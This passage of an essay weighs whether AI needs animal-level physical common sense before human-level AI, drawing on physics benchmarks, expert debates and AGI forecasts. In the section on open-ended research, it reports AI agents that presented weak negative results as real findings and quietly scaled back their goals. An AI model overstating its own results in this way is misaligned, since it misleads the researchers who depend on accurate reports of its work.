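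The videos come in sets of four so that a model can't succeed just by learning to treat one kind of motion as impossible. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and the ball either goes straight or changes course. Going straight is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course is possible only when the brick is there.

The researchers asked the language models whether each video was plausible. They measured the prediction error of the models that predict video, because an impossible event should be harder to predict. The table gives the percentage correct on the main set of videos and on the original IntPhys test, which used much simpler scenes. Guessing would score 50%.

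| System | Type | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model that takes video | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| Cosmos | Video generator | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| V-JEPA | JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | JEPA | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 |

The older V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on simple scenes but close to chance on realistic ones, where the camera moved and objects stayed out of sight for longer. The scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most models and reported the best result.

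These results count against LeCun's argument from quantity. V-JEPA 2's training set contained more than 60 times as many hours of video as the four-year-old in his example had been awake, yet the model did far worse than people at detecting impossible events. The comparison is not exact, because the model processed short clips at low resolution, and a better version might learn more from the same material. But switching from text to video wasn't enough by itself, and V-JEPA 2 scored only two points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

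In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested conservation, another ability from child psychology. A child with this ability knows that pouring water into a taller glass does not change the amount of water. The researchers filmed 192 such events, including someone spreading out a row of coins and flattening a lump of playdough. They matched each with a video in which the amount did change, then showed still frames to 112 models that take images and text.

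With three answers to choose from, the models scored between about 20% and 69% overall, while six people averaged 98%. Models that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. Many mostly answered "the same" whatever happened. Luo and colleagues therefore counted how often a model got both videos in a pair right, which random guessing would achieve about 11% of the time. Of the 112 models, 82 scored below 10%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got more than a third of the pairs right.

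In the most revealing test, the researchers gave 62 of the models the conservation questions with plain white images instead of the real pictures. The models gave the correct answer, "the same", 86% of the time, compared with only about 60% with the real pictures. They had apparently learned from text that pouring or flattening leaves the amount unchanged, but could not connect this rule to what the pictures showed. This is close to the grounding problem that Shanahan and colleagues had described, although these models had access to images.

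However, Luo and colleagues' title is an overstatement. Three models scored well above chance on the pairs, and developers have released stronger ones since. But size made almost no difference on the conservation videos among models of 1 to 76 billion parameters, though larger models did somewhat better when the amount changed. This makes it less likely that size alone will fix the problem, but it is little evidence about whether better training data or a different way of processing video would.

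Video generators have trouble with hidden objects too. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them by giving each the first half of an animation and having it generate the rest. In one task, three identical cups stand on a turntable, with a ball under the front cup. The turntable makes a half-turn, so the ball should end up under the cup at the back. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but then lifted the cup at the front. Animals that fail the invisible displacement test make the same mistake. In another task, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash's video ended with four balls.

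The study doesn't show how often such failures happen. Twenty people compared pairs of videos and chose the better one based on object permanence, natural motion and the match with the written description. A model could win a comparison by making a less glaring mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on 1.5 million animations of hidden and colliding objects, and it came third overall. It ranked first on tasks where a screen passes in front of objects that stay still, but eighth on collisions. The training clips came from the same 150 programs that produced the test, with details such as lighting and colour varied, so the model's high rank suggests that training can teach these particular kinds of scene. A transfer test would show whether the model could also keep track of a ball in an unfamiliar kind of scene.

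### Language models with eyes and wheels

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued against LeCun in a public debate, saying that language models can keep improving as developers scale them up. Scott Alexander's retest of Marcus's questions had shown that past failures are a poor guide to such models' limits. The newer tests give Brown's view some support, since the few models that did well on Luo and colleagues' paired videos were leading general-purpose systems not built specially for physical reasoning.

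Language models can also take in the kinds of data that LeCun says they lack. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. A future system could use language for instructions and reasoning, and a JEPA-style predictor for movement. Such a system would need more than text, contrary to the strictest bypass view, and it would acquire language before it learned to act, reversing the order that Shanahan and colleagues recommended.

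Companies including Figure and Google DeepMind already build language models into robots, according to Digitimes. In late 2025 the research company Andon Labs had six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, control a small wheeled robot in a test called Butter-Bench. The robot had to find its way around, recognise things and deal with people on errands such as fetching butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. Since the robot could physically do the tasks, most of the gap came from the models' decisions. Some of their mistakes were basic, such as misjudging the ground or failing to account for the robot having wheels.

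Stronger models have since struggled with BuilderBench, a test in which an agent must experiment in a physics simulator to learn how to build structures from blocks. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on leading models of March 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, failed the hard tasks. The researchers suspect the agents failed mainly because they explored too little, trying too few different actions and ideas to discover what works. If so, a model could know a lot about how blocks behave and still fail because it is bad at discovering what it doesn't know.

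## What the dispute implies for forecasts of human-level AI

Some AI systems still lose track of a ball hidden under a cup. Whether such failures are a reason to expect AGI later depends on how physical common sense relates to people's other abilities.

### Required, skipped, or needed only for physical work

Let *A* be the year AI reaches animal-level physical common sense. Let *L* be the year training mainly on language would produce AI as good as people at office work, if nothing physical prevented it.

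On the prerequisite view, human-level AI cannot arrive before *A*, however early *L* is. A forecaster who holds this view should watch how AI does with cups, fences and blocks, and should hardly change the forecast when a language model passes another written exam. On the bypass view, AI reaches human level in *L* and picks up physical skills along the way or afterwards, so a failed cup test is almost no evidence about the date.

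Physical common sense might also matter only for physical work. AI would then match people at office work in *L*, but at all work only once both *L* and *A* have passed. Suppose *L* is 2032 and *A* is 2040 (both invented). The prerequisite view then puts human-level AI in 2040 at the earliest, and the bypass view puts it in 2032. If physical common sense matters only for physical work, AI matches accountants in 2032 and plumbers in 2040.

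The two dates may not be independent. AI that could do a researcher's job in 2032 might help to build better robots, which would bring forward the date for plumbers. How much earlier that date would be depends on whether robotics mainly lacks ideas or mainly lacks experience of the physical world, which takes time to collect.

### What counts as AGI

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from differing definitions of human-level AI. Andrej Karpathy recalled that when he worked at OpenAI in its early days, people there used "AGI" for a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, he called the current practice of leaving out physical tasks "a pretty major concession". He guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home.

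So two forecasters could agree on exactly what machines will be able to do in 2035 and still disagree about whether AGI will exist by then. If AI can do all office work but cannot fix a sink, it meets the narrower definition but not the original one.

Leaving plumbing out of the definition does not settle the whole dispute. If Shanahan and colleagues were right about the falling rock, the exclusion makes little difference, because accountants also need a grasp of objects, space and cause.

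### Squirrels and ghosts

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, defended starting with animals in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface".

Sutton thinks a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal learns what will happen. Throughout its life, an animal pursues goals by trying things, seeing the results, and adjusting when they surprise it. Sutton said that a language model has no goal in the outside world, and that its network does not change when a conversation takes an unexpected turn. He accepted that people also learn by imitating their elders, but saw this as a small addition to learning by trial and error.

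Sutton's claim differs from that of Shanahan and colleagues, who wanted AI to understand what an animal understands. Sutton wants it to learn the way an animal does, and a machine could do either without the other. The agents of 2019 learned by trial and error, though only during training, and most of them could not find hidden food. This would not surprise Sutton, who thinks today's deep learning methods are bad at applying what they learn in one situation to another.

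The weakest step in Sutton's argument is the inference that, because people share so much with squirrels, little will remain to be understood once we understand squirrels. People were animals before they had language, as he said, but the order in which evolution worked doesn't show how hard the last part is or whether engineers must follow the same order. Patel pointed out that no animal can go to the Moon or make semiconductors. Sutton was also talking about *understanding* human intelligence, and a company might build a machine that does an accountant's work without understanding human or animal intelligence.

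He has since started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, a larger share than the word "veneer" suggests.

Karpathy (2025) replied to the squirrel argument in *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay published on 1 October. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. Karpathy argued that it cannot have learned this from scratch and that evolution must have built most of the skill into its brain, much as Zador had argued in 2019. AI companies cannot rerun evolution. Instead, they can train a network on a great many web pages, a step Karpathy called "our crappy evolution", and the network can then go on to learn by trial and error from that starting point.

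Karpathy thinks training a language model produces a different kind of mind, a "ghost" made from human documents. Ghosts might become more like animals over time, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still change the world. His later essay *The space of minds* explains why such minds have odd gaps. Evolution pushes animals towards general ability because they face many kinds of problem and failing at any of them can be fatal, whereas a language model can survive without being able to count the letters in a word.

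The zebra example shows that a learner needs a good starting point, but not that web pages supply the right one, which is the weakest part of Karpathy's argument. Patel pressed him on a related point in their interview. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly pass on a way of learning, whereas training on the web passes on a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He said this training both fills the network with facts and builds the internal machinery that lets it learn from a prompt, and he thought models might do better with fewer of the facts.

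The comparison with planes has a similar limit. Planes prove that something can fly without flapping, but people only know this because planes fly.

Although Karpathy rejected the squirrel route, he did not expect AGI soon. He told Patel that AI agents were about a decade away from working like an employee or an intern, partly because models cannot keep learning on the job. Patel expects both Karpathy and Sutton to be partly right. On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that language models would reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

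### Dates and what they are dates for

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that AGI was five to ten years away. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, which leaves it unclear whether it must also do physical tasks such as fixing a sink. LeCun told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer, because machines still needed the ability to learn how the world works from video, and to remember, reason and plan.

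The most carefully defined forecast comes from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked them about a commercially available AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

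The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Experts' answers imply that AGI becomes as likely as not in roughly the late 2050s, later than the often-quoted 2050. The 2050 figure assumes that AGI comes this century, and the experts put a 20% chance on it not doing so. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which falls about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

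These dates are surprisingly late for a definition that excludes physical work. If the panel members held the bypass view and expected language models to keep improving quickly, they should have given earlier dates. The reasons for the expected delay are not clear from the forecasts. The panel members may think that office work needs physical common sense, or doubt that AI will reach the top tenth of *every* profession.

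Some forecasts do not consider physical ability. The AI Futures Model predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A machine could reach this milestone without passing a cup test. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that its forecasters' timelines have become slightly shorter.

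The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked about methods instead of dates in a survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is consistent with the low support for scaling among language researchers in 2022, but it does not show that respondents held the prerequisite view. They might have thought that current approaches lacked physical common sense, memory, or something else.

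### Mathematics without the animal step

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a model whose training began on 28 August had already resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems.

In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented further results. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Another result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Many computer scientists had assumed this hypothesis, which holds that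 the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size.

In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). AI solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, 14 years before that date. This suggests that the experts expected slower progress in mathematics, although one early success does not refute a 60% forecast. The experts gave their 2050 date in April and May 2026, before any of these results.

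The proofs are strong evidence that animal common sense is not a strict prerequisite for mathematics. In 2026 AI resolved a central problem about how fluids move, while most of the models that Luo and colleagues tested could not reliably tell from pictures whether pouring water changes its amount. These were different systems, so the results do not prove that a single system can solve such a problem and also fail the water test. But no known system has the all-round physical common sense of a dog, so AI reached this level of mathematics before it matched animal common sense.

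A defender of the prerequisite view could answer that the model got its physical understanding from people. Mathematicians have bodies, and they developed ideas such as waves and needles partly by living among real ones. That may well be true, but it only means that someone needed physical experience. If a machine can gain the same understanding by reading, it does not need to match animal common sense first.

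Sutton has a better answer. When Patel raised mathematics in 2025, Sutton said it was different because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, while the empirical world "has to be learned". He said this a year before the new proofs, so he cannot have invented the exception to explain them away. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the view that all advanced reasoning needs an animal foundation, but they barely weaken Sutton's position.

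### Why open-ended work lags behind

If AI were as good at all office work as it is at mathematics, it would be close to meeting the definition of human-level AI that excludes physical tasks. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

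Their evidence includes a test of whether AI can do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes giving an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what it wrote.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many faults, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with hours to spare and more than half the money for AI use unspent.

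Missing physical common sense is a poor explanation for most of this. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables, so the agents had no physical objects to keep track of. The closest link to animal common sense is in judging time. Kirgis and colleagues thought the agents had no intuitive grasp of what their time limit meant, and an animal looking for food has to judge when to stay and when to move on. But this fits Sutton's concern with learning from consequences better than it fits Shanahan and colleagues' concern with objects and space. The agents that gave up exploring too early in BuilderBench may have had a similar weakness.

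A simpler explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check its work. A proof checker can score millions of attempts, and developers can reward the ones that succeed. Nobody can score research ideas as easily. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. An agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store, a long and messy job with a clear finish. The one human intervention, after the agent lost track of some login details, was avoidable.

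The research test covered only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the papers. Stronger models have come out since. Still, if checking explains most of the gap, forecasters should pay more attention to whether developers find good ways to score open-ended work than to how models do on cup tests.

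### How much the dispute moves a forecast

Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose a forecaster gives the bypass view a 70% chance of being right, and thinks that if it is, there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. She gives the prerequisite view the other 30%, and thinks that if it is right, the chance of AGI by 2035 is only 10%. Her overall forecast is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

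or 45%. The table shows how the forecast changes with the weight she puts on the bypass view. The last column is for someone who expects AI to gain physical common sense soon, and so gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 even if the prerequisite view is right.

| Weight on the bypass view (%) | Forecast if the prerequisite view gives 10% | Forecast if the prerequisite view gives 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 42 |
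| 30 | 25 | 46 |
| 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 70 | 45 | 54 |
| 90 | 55 | 58 |

The dispute matters a lot in the middle column, where each 10-point change in the weight moves the forecast by 5 points. In the last column, the same change moves the forecast by only 2 points. Someone who holds the prerequisite view can still expect AGI fairly soon if she is optimistic about world models or robots.

The definition can matter just as much. Suppose the forecaster splits her 70% in two. She gives 40% to the idea that AI can skip physical common sense altogether, and 30% to the idea that only physical work needs it. For office work her forecast is still 45%. But if AGI has to include physical work, and she thinks that this has only a 10% chance by 2035 when it needs physical common sense, her forecast becomes

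0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.30

She has lowered her forecast from 45% to 30% without changing her mind about anything except what to call AGI.

The effect of the new mathematics on her forecast depends on which prerequisite view she is comparing with the bypass view. If she thinks such proofs were four times as likely under the bypass view, her odds on that view rise from 70:30 to 280:30, or about 90%, and her original forecast rises from 45% to 55%. If the prerequisite view is Sutton's, which treats mathematics as a special case, the proofs were about equally likely under both views, and her forecast should stay at 45%.
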